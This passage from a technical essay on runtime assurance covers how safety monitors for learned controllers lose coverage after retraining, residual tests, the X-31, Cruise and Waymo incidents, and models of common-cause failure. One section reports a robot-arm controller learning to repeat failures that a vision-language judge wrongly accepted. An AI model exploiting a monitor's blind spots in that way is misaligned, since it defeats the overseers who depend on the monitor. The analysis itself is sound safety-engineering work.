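| Before training | 80 | 20 | 76% | 24 |
| Training removes easy hazards | 20 | 20 | 55% | 18 |
| Training also adds hard hazards | 20 | 30 | 48% | 26 |

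In the second row, coverage falls but the car is safer, because removing easy hazards cannot cause crashes. The car becomes more dangerous only if hazards that the monitor tends to miss become more common, as in the third row. A fall in coverage is therefore a sign that the old estimate no longer applies, but a designer needs the whole system's crash rate to know whether the car has become less safe.

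Terrosi and colleagues offer their result as proof that the effect exists, but they don't claim it is common. Their car crashed about once every one to three kilometres without the monitor, they followed only one training run, and the monitor's false alarms could not cause accidents in their set-up.

In October 2026, Guan, Zhang and colleagues, in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, found a similar shift with a learned monitor. A simulated robot arm had to place a cube in a tray. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, looked at a picture from a low camera in front and judged whether the arm had succeeded. The judge stayed the same throughout and had no influence on training, which kept only the attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes. The experiment had 20 repetitions, each with 500 attempts per training condition. A "hover" is a failure in which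 the arm is still holding the cube above the tray floor:

| | No training | Trained on true successes |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Hovers, as a share of attempts | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Hovers that the judge accepted as successes | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Accepted hovers, as a share of attempts | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| Hovers below the tray's rim | 31.3% | 52.6% |

The last row suggests why the judge missed more of the remaining hovers. Below the rim, the side of the tray can hide the gap under the cube. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it. Unlike in the driving study, the system improved overall, because the hover rate fell much faster than the judge's miss rate rose.

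Learning to succeed caused only part of the shift. When the researchers refitted the controller to all its attempts, good and bad, the judge accepted 41.4% of hovers. The controller had only a few adjustable numbers and used the same height setting whether it released the cube or held on to it, so learning to release lower may also have lowered the hovers. Guan and colleagues say a neural controller might not have this link. The main result also comes from one judge, one task and one camera view, with only 175 hovers left after training.

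Using the monitor's verdicts to train the primary can do more harm. In the worst of eight further settings, a judge chose which attempts to learn from, and the final controller succeeded 75.8% of the time. When the researchers kept the number of correct and incorrect verdicts in each round but shuffled which attempts received them, the success rate was 92.8%. The judge's mistakes favoured one kind of failure, a cube left on the table behind the tray, and the controller learned to repeat it. The effect was clear in four of the eight settings. In an earlier run of the worst setting, adding a second camera view raised the success rate from 75.6% to 94.0%.

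### When the primary can be replaced without a new safety argument

These results seem to conflict with a theorem by Wan and colleagues, who also proved the limit on what a monitor can achieve when two states look alike. Under the theorem, developers can retrain or replace the primary, even while the plant is running, without changing the bound on the risk.

The monitor again draws up its set of acceptable actions in advance, and it fails at a decision if the set contains even one action that is not viable. Let αₜ be an upper limit on the probability of this at decision t, whichever primary is running and whatever has happened so far. Let η be the remaining risk in the fallback's own certificate. Then over T decisions

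P(safety violation) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

A bad proposal can reach the plant only if it is in the set, so the primary can do harm only when the monitor has failed. The bound already covers the worst possible primary, which would pick a bad action every time the set contained one. The primary's quality therefore affects how often the fallback has to take over, but not the bound.

The primary must have no other route to the actuators, and it must not be able to make the monitor use a larger set, for instance by reporting high confidence. The risk also adds up over time. Ten decisions a second is 36,000 an hour, so even a limit of one in a billion per decision allows a total risk of about 1 in 28,000 per hour, plus η.

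Testing actions one at a time is not enough if the primary can keep proposing new ones until one passes. If the primary proposes only bad actions and the test wrongly passes each with an independent probability of 5%, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40 after ten tries and 0.92 after fifty.

The monitors in the two experiments do not meet the theorem's condition. The 75% coverage is an average over the hazards that one version of the driver caused, and another driver could cause mostly hazards that the monitor misses. The vision-language judge assesses results rather than proposed actions, so the theorem does not apply to it directly, but the judge has the same weakness. If a controller's only failures were hovers below the rim, the judge would miss about 92% of them. Wan and colleagues warn that calibrating a monitor on one primary's runs does not by itself give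 a guarantee for other primaries.

A designer with a proven limit on αₜ for every possible primary can therefore keep the same safety argument when the primary changes. The proof still has to cover the conditions the plant will meet, since ice can make the set wrong under any primary. A designer who has only measured coverage needs to retest the whole system after each retraining, as Terrosi and colleagues recommend. Retesting takes more attempts as the primary improves. To collect 100 hovers, Guan and colleagues would need about 630 attempts by the untrained controller but 5,700 by the trained one. Staging hard cases, such as hovers just below the rim, reveals what the monitor misses in fewer attempts, but it does not show how often the new primary will produce those cases.

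## Check whether the switch can fail along with both controllers

The proof behind runtime assurance requires a working switch monitor as well as a sound fallback. The monitor also depends on assumptions, which we call set C, alongside set A for the primary and set B for the fallback. Retraining the primary or an event on the road can violate assumptions in C and weaken the monitor, even if the monitor itself is unchanged.

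A working monitor puts a sound controller in charge whenever there is one. If C is false, it may leave a bad primary in control, or hand control from a good primary to a fallback that doesn't suit the conditions. An event can therefore be dangerous without affecting both controllers:

| What one event voids | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Any one of the three | A sound controller can still keep the plant safe |
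| Primary and fallback | Neither controller is sound |
| Primary and monitor | The primary stays in control, although the fallback is sound |
| Fallback and monitor | Control passes from a sound primary to an unsound fallback |

Low sun, for example, affected only the example car's primary. But suppose the monitor uses the camera to confirm that an echo from the range sensor is a real obstacle, so that the car doesn't brake for manhole covers. The sun then hides the obstacle from the primary and the monitor together. The fallback doesn't use the camera and could have stopped the car, but it never engages. The table of events against assumptions needs a third column, for the monitor, and a designer can fill it in by asking four things:

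- What does the monitor read?
- Which model predicts what it should read?
- How long does it take to react, compared with the time available?
- Can control still pass to the fallback at that moment?

### What the monitor reads

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors for learned components into three types. The first checks whether the system was designed for the current operating conditions, such as speed or weather. The second compares incoming data with the training data. The third checks the network's internal states or outputs for signs that this particular network is about to be wrong.

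All three checks could miss ice. A check on operating conditions would need a thermometer or a weather report, and someone would have had to include ice in the list of conditions to check. A comparison with the training images might flag snow but miss clear ice, which can look like the many wet roads in the training data. A monitor that reads only the network would find nothing unusual in the image or the plan.

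Older safety monitors often avoid this problem by using a second source of information about the plant. Dario and colleagues point out that this is difficult for camera-based tasks, where there may be no straightforward alternative to a neural network. The monitor may then be a second network that processes the same images.

### Residual tests

Many monitors compare a measurement with a prediction of it. The difference is the residual:

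r = y − ŷ

where y is the measurement and ŷ the prediction. The monitor raises an alarm if r exceeds a threshold in either direction. RSimplex's estimate of damage is a smoothed residual, and Cao and Bansal's comparison of predicted and actual camera images works on the same principle.

Write x for the true value, b for the error in the measurement and c for the error in the prediction. Then y = x + b and ŷ = x + c, so

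r = b − c

The true value cancels out, so the test responds only to the difference between the two errors. If the measurement and the prediction are both 10 m too long, the residual is zero.

Errors easily match like this because a prediction usually starts from the previous measurement. The car's monitor might predict the next range by taking the last one and subtracting the distance travelled since then. A constant error then cancels, as it did with the muddy range sensor, and a slowly growing error nearly cancels. Suppose mud makes the range error grow by 0.5 m every second. With ten checks a second, each residual is only 0.05 m. It never exceeds a 0.2 m threshold, yet after 20 seconds the sensor reads 10 m too long. If the 10 m error had appeared all at once, the residual would have been 10 m for only one check. The next prediction would have started from the wrong reading, and the residual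 would have returned to zero.

Adding up the residuals over time would reveal the drift, since they all have the same sign. But a speed reading that is wrong by 0.5 m/s produces the same sum, and the primary's entry in the assumption register allows twice that error. To tell drift from a speed error, the monitor needs a prediction from another source. Wang and colleagues argue more generally, in their survey of world models, that a model's evaluation of a controller is useful only if the model is sufficiently independent of that controller.

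The residual also stays at zero on ice while the car cruises at 20 m/s. The tyres need hardly any grip at constant speed, so the model predicts 20 m/s and the speed sensor reads 20 m/s whatever the friction coefficient. The prediction goes wrong only when the commanded deceleration exceeds 1.96 m/s², the most the ice can provide. If the car does not brake before the fallback engages at 45 m, the test cannot detect the ice any earlier.

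Even then, the switch might not trigger. Many cars calculate speed from the rotation of the wheels, and a braked wheel on ice turns more slowly than the car is moving. After one second of full braking from 20 m/s, a model with a friction coefficient of 0.5 predicts 15.1 m/s, but the car is actually moving at 18.0 m/s. If the wheels are slipping by 16%, the measured speed is 15.2 m/s and the residual is about 0.1 m/s, because ice makes the prediction and the measurement wrong by almost the same amount. Ice also makes the speed entry in the register false for both controllers, which the original table of events missed.

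### How fast the monitor reacts

With a friction coefficient of 0.2, the car must start braking 102 m from the obstacle. At 20 m/s, every tenth of a second of delay costs 2 m:

| Gap when braking starts | Delay past the last safe moment | Speed at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 102 m | None | Stops in time |
| 100 m | 0.1 s | 2.8 m/s |
| 90 m | 0.6 s | 6.8 m/s |
| 80 m | 1.1 s | 9.3 m/s |
| 60 m | 2.1 s | 12.8 m/s |
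| 45 m | 2.8 s | 14.9 m/s |

Even with an alarm at 80 m, almost twice the distance the fallback was designed to use, the car hits the obstacle at 9.3 m/s (33 km/h). As with the muddy range sensor, the impact speed rises steeply at first, so even a tenth of a second matters.

The delay includes more than the monitor's computing time. An estimator that works from a window of past readings describes the plant as it was some steps ago, and Al-Eryani counts this lag as part of the delay the switch has to tolerate. Suppose the car estimates friction from five readings taken a tenth of a second apart, so the estimate is 0.4 s old. The monitor waits for two more readings to confirm the alarm, which takes 0.2 s, and the brakes need 0.08 s to reach full force. The car covers 13.6 m in that time, so the evidence of ice has to start arriving at about 116 m. Dropping the confirmation would save 4 m but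 cause more false alarms.

The car could get evidence that early by braking briefly now and then to test its grip. The test has to be fairly firm, because gentle braking at 1 m/s² works as well on this ice as on dry asphalt. A half-second brake command of 3 m/s² would slow the car by 1.5 m/s on a dry road and by about 1 m/s on ice. A good speed measurement could detect that difference, provided it wasn't taken from the wheels.

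But no test of the tyres can detect ice that the car hasn't reached. If the ice begins 80 m before the obstacle and the car reaches it at 20 m/s, the car will still hit the obstacle at 9.3 m/s even if the alarm sounds immediately. To avoid the collision, the car needs either a warning before it reaches the ice, such as from a weather report or another car's data, or a lower speed whenever ice is possible.

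### Whether control can still be handed over

A timely alarm doesn't help if the fallback can't take over. In the car, the fallback's computer must be running, and its commands must reach the brakes even if the primary has frozen while controlling them. Designers can make the fallback the default, so that the primary keeps control only while the monitor keeps renewing its permission. If the monitor stops working, permission lapses and the fallback brakes the car. This doesn't protect against a false reading, because the monitor will keep renewing permission as usual.

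Sometimes a person is the switch, as on the X-31. The handover then also depends on what that person has been told.

### The X-31: a fallback that nobody selected

The X-31 was a US–German research aircraft built to manoeuvre at very high angles of attack. Its computers moved the control surfaces in response to the pilot's inputs, and adjusted the strength of that response for airspeed, altitude and angle of attack. *Breaking the mishap chain* (Merlin, Bendrick and Holland, 2012) draws on NASA's accident report to describe the aircraft's accident on 19 January 1995. Ice partly blocked the airspeed probe, so the indicated speed was much too low. The computers therefore made the control surfaces respond too strongly, and the aircraft became unstable. The pilot, Karl-Heinz Lang, ejected and suffered serious back injuries.

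The aircraft had a fallback mode for this, called R3. It ignored the air data and used fixed settings that kept the aircraft stable over a wide range of speeds, including landing speeds. Pilots had landed safely in R3 after earlier failures of an air data computer. Lang had to press one button to select it.

The automatic monitor gave no useful warning because it could recognise an air data failure only if the aircraft's two air data computers disagreed, and both got their pressure from the same probe. In the notation above, b and c were equal, so the residual stayed near zero as the ice built up. Levine's *X-31's loss* reports that John Bosworth, the project's chief engineer, later explained that the air data was redundant electronically but not mechanically.

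People on the project had come close to finding this. A 1989 safety analysis listed a plugged probe as a possible cause of airspeed failure, but listed the effect as a switch to a backup mode. In a 1992 study, NASA accepted the risk because it expected the air data computers to identify bad data. Simulations before the first flight had shown that false pressures could make the aircraft uncontrollable. The engineers didn't file a problem report because they thought only a sudden event, such as a bird strike, could cause such a failure, and they calculated that the pilot would have time to select R3.

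That left Lang as the last monitor, and he too relied on a false assumption. He suspected ice and flipped the switch for the probe's heater, but the team had replaced the heated probe with an unheated one that measured better at steep angles and turned out to ice up more easily. The notice of the change was lost before publication, the cockpit switch wasn't labeled as inoperative, and four of the five active pilots believed the heater still worked. An engineer in the control room pointed out that it didn't, but the test conductor told Lang only during the landing checks, seconds before the aircraft went out of control.

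The aircraft had enough information to detect the fault. At one point the display showed 207 knots at an angle of attack of 20 degrees, a combination Merlin and colleagues call impossible at that power setting. If a residual test had predicted airspeed from engine power and angle of attack, its prediction would have been independent of the frozen probe.

### Cruise: a fallback chosen for the wrong collision

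On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet, according to the law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California regulator. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together the sequence from that report and from a technical review by the engineering firm Exponent:

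| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The front bumper hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and the car classifies this as a side impact |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop with the pedestrian underneath |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 s | A front wheel spins because the pedestrian's body is resisting the car's motion |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see the car already pulling over |
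| 5.8 s | Wheel slip puts the car into a degraded mode, which slows it to a stop |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

The car could have stayed where it was or pulled over to get out of the traffic. Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a minor side impact, but it assumes that nothing is under the car, and the system had no separate check for that. A mapping error also contributed. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car failed to identify that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

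The misclassification had the same cause as part of the failure to avoid the pedestrian. To classify the collision, the car relied on its tracking of nearby objects just before impact. Exponent credited the car with accurately tracking her, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), but in Koopman's timeline the tracking lapsed two seconds before impact and was intermittent from then on. At impact, the car's bodywork hid much of her from the lidar. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so the cause was a false assumption.

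The wheel-slip monitor, which didn't use the tracking, ended the dragging. It never identified a person, but it detected that the car wasn't moving as commanded. Without it, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed the remote staff's approval before moving again. The staff had no chance to intervene in the twentieth of a second between the stop and the pullover. Requiring approval protects the pedestrian, but it adds the assumption that someone is free to answer.

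### Waymo: a fallback that too many cars needed at once

Waymo's robotaxis already had a rule of this sort for traffic lights without power. They treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco.

Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California regulator. The cars coped for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume, answers slowed down, and some cars waited at dark intersections. The company suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of these stops, the car resumed driving by itself.

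So one event, the power cut, gave many cars a reason to request help, and the number of requests overwhelmed the assistants who were supposed to provide it. The power cut doesn't seem to have affected the assistants directly, since The Voice of San Francisco, reporting on a city hearing in March 2026, places them in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Some of Waymo's facilities lost power, but the filing mentions this only as a reason for calling cars back to the depot from about 3 pm.

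The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), so "confused" is too strong a word for most of them. The count of 1,593 stops includes ordinary traffic jams, so unanswered requests didn't cause all of them, and Waymo hasn't published a breakdown. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

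Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty for some 3,000 cars. Whether that is enough depends on how the requests are spread over time. In an invented example, all 70 assistants serve 800 cars and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can answer 140 requests a minute. If each car sends one request per half hour of driving, the assistants receive about 27 a minute and are mostly idle. If a blackout makes each car send one after every three minutes of driving, 800 moving cars would send 267 a minute. The queue then grows until 380 cars are stopped, each waiting about 2.7 minutes, and the 420 still driving send only 140 requests a minute. The fallback therefore depends on requests not exceeding 140 a minute, and this assumption belongs in the register with the friction coefficient.

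Waiting is also more harmful for a fleet than for one car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted at least 63 cars that someone had to retrieve by hand, and reported that stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one city employee spent 53 minutes on hold. According to an analysis from Stanford CIS, some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to sort out if the remote system treats each car as independent.

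Waymo introduced the confirmation rule early in its deployment, and the rule had worked in smaller outages. The company has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. The alert is in effect a monitor for the fleet, and it might have shortened the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension. Waymo can also now mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there ask for confirmation less often, which reduces the load but relies more heavily on the primary controller.

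### Why the three cases need different remedies

The X-31's icing defeated the primary and the monitor, and left a sound fallback, R3, unused. Improving R3 would not have saved the aircraft. It needed a second source of airspeed information, or a pilot who knew that the heater was not working.

Cruise's car quickly switched to a fallback, but the collision had made both the selection process and the selected fallback fail. If there are several fallbacks, each needs its own list of assumptions. When the monitor can't establish which list holds, the safest choice is usually the fallback that assumes least. After a collision, staying still assumes less about what is under the car than driving to the kerb does.

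In San Francisco, the cars selected the intended fallback, which would have worked for any one of them alone. It failed because so many cars selected it at the same time. Testing a single car can't reveal this problem, so the designer has to work out what happens when the whole fleet requests help in the same hour.

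## Estimate the probability that both fail

Accidents such as the X-31's show how several layers of protection can fail together, but not how often. To judge whether a pair of controllers is safe enough, a designer needs the probability that both fail. For the example car, a demand is an obstacle it has to stop for, and the pair fails on a demand if neither controller would stop the car in time. We first assume that the switch monitor works.

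Multiplying the two controllers' failure probabilities gives the probability that both fail only if the failures are independent. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) uses this calculation for a car with two separate sensing channels, each of which fails with probability p, and gets p² for both failing. Littlewood and Rushby point out that failures of two channels are usually positively correlated to some extent, so the true probability is higher than the product. Several models estimate how much higher, and they differ mainly in what a designer has to know to use them.

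### A fixed share of common failures

The beta-factor model needs only one number besides p. It assumes that a fixed share β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable both components, and that the remaining failures are independent. Then

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.001 and β = 5%, the first term is 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the second is about 9 × 10⁻⁷. Their sum is 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is 51 times the 10⁻⁶ obtained by multiplying the two failure probabilities. If both components become ten times more reliable and β stays at 5%, that product falls by a factor of 100, but the joint failure probability falls by a factor of only about 10.

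In *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026) compare four designs for driverless motorway driving, some of which have a primary, a checker and a fallback. They attribute a fixed share of each complex subsystem's failures to common causes. In their model, each of these subsystems fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and common causes account for 5%, 12.5% or 20% of that rate. These shares are preliminary estimates that the researchers agreed with an industry working group.

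In their results, a larger share of common-cause failures lengthened the average time to failure, because the model counts the loss of several subsystems to one cause as a single event. Three subsystems that each fail separately at a rate λ produce failures at a rate of 3λ. If one cause disables all three at rate λ, there are a third as many failure events, though each is worse. The average also treats a safe stop and a loss of control alike, as the end of operation. For both reasons, it is a poor measure of protection against common causes.

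The formula above also assumes that both components fail equally often, which is rarely true of a learned primary and a simple fallback. If the primary fails on 1 demand in 100 and 5 per cent of those failures also defeat the fallback, both fail on 1 demand in 2,000. That is impossible if the fallback fails on only 1 demand in 10,000. The percentage therefore has to be a share of the fallback's failures.

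The main difficulty is choosing β. The model doesn't connect β to ice, mud or any other event in the designer's table, so a value from one pair of components may be wrong for another pair, or for the same pair on different roads.

### Demands of varying difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee proposed in 1985 that even programs written by teams with no contact tend to fail on the same demands, because some demands are harder than others. If one program fails, the demand was probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

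Their model describes this with a difficulty function θ(x). Imagine all the programs that a development process could have produced for a given job. θ(x) is the probability that a program picked at random from these fails on demand x. Two programs picked separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all demands gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average and Var the variance. The variance is zero only if every demand is equally hard. Otherwise joint failure is more likely than the product suggests, even though the developers worked independently.

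In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to two different development processes, each with its own difficulty function. The variance then becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the demands that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. If they tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative, and A and B fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

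Here is an invented case for the car, in which the two controllers fail independently on any given kind of road:

| Road | Share of demands | Primary fails | Fallback fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
| Icy | 1% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| All roads | 100% | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |

Each controller fails on 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0011 of all demands. Multiplying this figure by itself gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, but the true probability that both fail is 10⁻⁴, about 83 times as high. The correlation between the failures is only 0.09, which would normally count as weak.

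Almost all the joint failures happen on ice, so if both controllers became ten times more reliable on dry roads, the probability of joint failure would still be 10⁻⁴. That improvement would raise β, the share of each controller's failures that coincide with a failure of the other, from about 9% to about 10%, so β is not a constant.

A different fallback might fail on 0.111% of dry demands and 0.01% of icy ones. Its overall failure rate is still 0.11%, so a designer comparing only overall rates would see no difference between the two fallbacks. But with this one, the pair fails on only 2.1 demands in 10 million, which is about a sixth of the product of the two controllers' overall failure rates and almost 480 times less than with the first fallback.

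The covariance is usually unknown, and Littlewood and Rushby add that it cannot easily be estimated. Dividing the demands by road condition, as in the table, helps, but only if the failures are independent within each condition. If the categories are too coarse, the estimate is too low. Suppose half the icy demands are on clear ice and half on snow, and each controller independently fails on 20% of the demands on clear ice and almost never on snow. Each controller's failure rate on icy roads is still 10%, but the probability that both fail there is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02, twice the figure in the table.

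### How often the fallback fails when it is needed

The probability of joint failure can also be written as

P(both fail) = P(primary fails) × P(fallback fails, given that the primary has failed)

In the car's first case, the last factor is 10⁻⁴ / 0.0011, or about 9%, compared with the fallback's overall failure rate of 0.11%. It is higher because 91% of the primary's failures happen on ice, although only 1% of demands do. A primary failure is therefore strong evidence that the road is icy, and the fallback fails 10% of the time on icy roads.

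The 9% figure matters because the fallback makes a difference only on demands where the primary would fail. A developer who tests the fallback on a representative sample of roads will measure a 0.11% failure rate and may believe that the fallback prevents 99.89% of the primary's accidents, when it prevents 91%.

Records of the fallback in service can mislead in the same way. Suppose nine of every ten handovers are false alarms, spread over the usual mix of roads. The fallback then fails on 0.9 × 0.11% + 0.1 × 9.1% ≈ 1% of all handovers, which is still only about a ninth of its 9.1% failure rate when the primary has really failed.

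The monitor can be part of the calculation as well. Hu and Seiler, in *A Probabilistic Method for Certification of Analytically Redundant Systems*, consider a primary sensor, a backup, and a detector that switches between them for good. Let q be the probability that a sensor fails within an hour, D the probability that the detector notices a failure of the primary in time, and F the probability of a false alarm during the hour. If failures and false alarms are rare, the probability that the system fails is approximately

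q(1 − D) + Dq² + Fq(1 − q)

The three terms are the probabilities of a missed failure, a correct switch to a backup that also fails, and a needless switch to a backup that fails. Hu and Seiler use sensors that fail on average once every 1,000 hours, so q is 0.001. With D = 0.999 and F = 0.001, each term is about 10⁻⁶ and the total is about 3 × 10⁻⁶.

The q² in the middle term assumes that the sensors fail independently. Hu and Seiler state that they neglect common failure modes, but that a similar analysis could include correlated failures. A simple way to include them is to replace q² with qr, where r is the backup's failure probability given that the primary has failed. If r is 9%, the middle term rises to 9 × 10⁻⁵, or 45 times the other two combined, so a better detector hardly helps once r is that high.

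### A fallback that might never fail

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to bound the joint failure probability without knowing the covariance. Their work began with the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its primary part had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The requirement was at most one failure per 1,000 demands. The secondary part was hard-wired and much simpler, so an engineer might reasonably believe that its design had no faults.

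Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Littlewood and Rushby call B perfect if it will never fail, however long it operates. (They leave random hardware failures aside.) The derivation has three steps:

1. If B is perfect, the pair cannot fail. The pair can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does. Then P(pair fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).
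3. B is either perfect or imperfect, and this is the same on every demand. For known values of the two probabilities, B's imperfection therefore carries no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The two events are independent, and P(pair fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

The covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula arises because a hard demand makes both failures more likely. Whether the fallback is imperfect does not change from one demand to the next, so A's failures cannot vary with it. The drawback is the pessimism in step 2, which gives an imperfect fallback no credit.

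In practice an assessor does not know either probability, and doubts about one may spread to the other. If A fails in testing, for example, the assessor may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, which is also a reason to doubt B. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C that the channels have some fault in common, and assume that the pair then certainly fails. This gives

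P(pair fails) ≤ C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, based on the limits regulators place on such claims. With 10⁻³ for A's failures and 10⁻² for B's imperfection, the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁵. If better engineering reduced both probabilities to 10⁻⁴, their product would be only 10⁻⁸, but the bound would still be about 10⁻⁵ because of C.

An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 had the kind of fault that C is meant to cover. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one the system judged healthier could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to one mistaken idea of how to judge a computer's health.

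For a monitor that shares sensors or other parts with the system it checks, they replace C with a separate term for failures of the shared parts. That term would cover the example car's muddy range sensor. The car's channel B also has to include the switch monitor, since even a perfect braking rule can't help if nothing activates it.

In the example of the car on ice, the fallback's proof covers friction coefficients of at least 0.5. If icy roads count as demands, the fallback fails on some demands, so P(B is imperfect) is 1 and the bound becomes C plus the primary's own failure rate, about 0.0011. This bound is true but useless, since it would also hold for a car with no fallback.

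A formal proof against a specification does not change this, because perfection depends on what happens in operation. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. A monitor on the Airbus A300 treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as bad data from a faulty data bus. When the aircraft stalled and really did roll that fast, the monitor worked as specified and triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' displays during the recovery. How well a rule like this matches reality varies between demands, so Littlewood and Rushby measure it as a reliability and do not count it towards perfection. The same applies to the rule that friction is at least 0.5.

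The bound is more useful if the designer applies it only where the proof holds. Suppose an assessor puts the probability that the fallback or monitor is imperfect on dry roads at 1%. The primary fails there on 1 demand in 10,000, so dry roads contribute at most

0.99 × (10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻²) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Icy roads need a separate estimate. With the failure rates from the table, they contribute 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴, about nine times as much. Without evidence of how the fallback performs on ice when the primary has failed, the designer has to assume that the fallback always fails, which raises the contribution to 10⁻³. More work on the proof for dry roads would not reduce either figure.

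### Later versions of the bound

The assessor has to choose C by judgement, and it must account for every link between their doubts about A and about B. *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) gives a version that works however the doubts are linked. Littlewood and Rushby summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that A fails on fewer than 1 demand in 10,000, and 90% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 1 in 10,000, they can be at least 85% confident that the pair fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100 million. The doubts of 5% and 10% are added because the conclusion can be wrong only if at least one of the claims is wrong, which has a probability of at most 15%.

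This does not account for how unreliable the channels might be if a claim is wrong. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the assessor has 95% confidence in each of two claims and can be 90% confident that the pair fails on fewer than 2 demands in 10 million. But the assessor's average estimate of the failure probability could be as high as 5%, because nothing rules out that both channels fail on almost every demand when the claims are wrong. If the assessor is also certain of two loose limits, that A fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000 and that B's probability of falling short is at most 10%, the average drops to about 5 in a million.

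Zhao and colleagues also relax the idea of perfection. No amount of testing can distinguish a perfect program from one that fails once in a trillion demands. In earlier work, members of the group found that, in the worst case, even infinitely many successful tests do not increase confidence in perfection. They therefore call a channel quasi-perfect if its probability of failure on demand is at most a very small number ε. For example, if a reactor protection system faces two demands a year for 50 years and ε = 10⁻⁴, a quasi-perfect system has about a 99% chance of handling all 100 demands without a failure.

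If B is quasi-perfect, the pair fails no more often than B does, which is at most ε. If it is not, assume as before that B fails whenever A does. Writing n for the probability that B is not quasi-perfect,

P(pair fails) ≤ ε(1 − n) + P(A fails) × n

Testing can now increase confidence. In an illustrative calculation, ε is 10⁻⁶, A fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000, and the assessor starts with a strong belief in B's development process. The limits on the pair's failure probability hold with at least 85% confidence:

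| Demands B has passed without failure | Upper limit on n | Upper limit on the pair's failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100,000 | 0.025 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 million | 0.0000013 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

Zhao and colleagues describe the improvement as modest for realistic amounts of testing.

A car's fallback that always fails on ice but otherwise works can be quasi-perfect with ε = 10⁻⁶ if at most one demand in a million is icy, but not if 1% are. A larger fleet needs a smaller ε. A million cars that each face 100 demands face 100 million in total, so ε would have to be about 10⁻¹⁰ for a 99% chance of no failure anywhere in the fleet.

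Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, found that these pessimistic assumptions can become optimistic once test results come in. The estimates remain conservative if the tests produce no failures, but failures of channel A alone can lead to the prediction that the pair is certain never to fail. This happens because an imperfect B is assumed to fail whenever A does, so if A fails and B does not, B must be perfect. In the car, a single successful rescue on a dry road would lead to the conclusion that the fallback can never fail, even though the car would still hit the obstacle on ice.

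Popov also compares recording only whether the pair as a whole failed with recording what each channel did. The first method is simpler, but it can produce more optimistic predictions, and it does not respond adequately if the supposedly perfect channel fails on its own. A developer should therefore record every failure of the fallback separately, including those on demands that the primary handled.

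### Approximate independence for driving sensors

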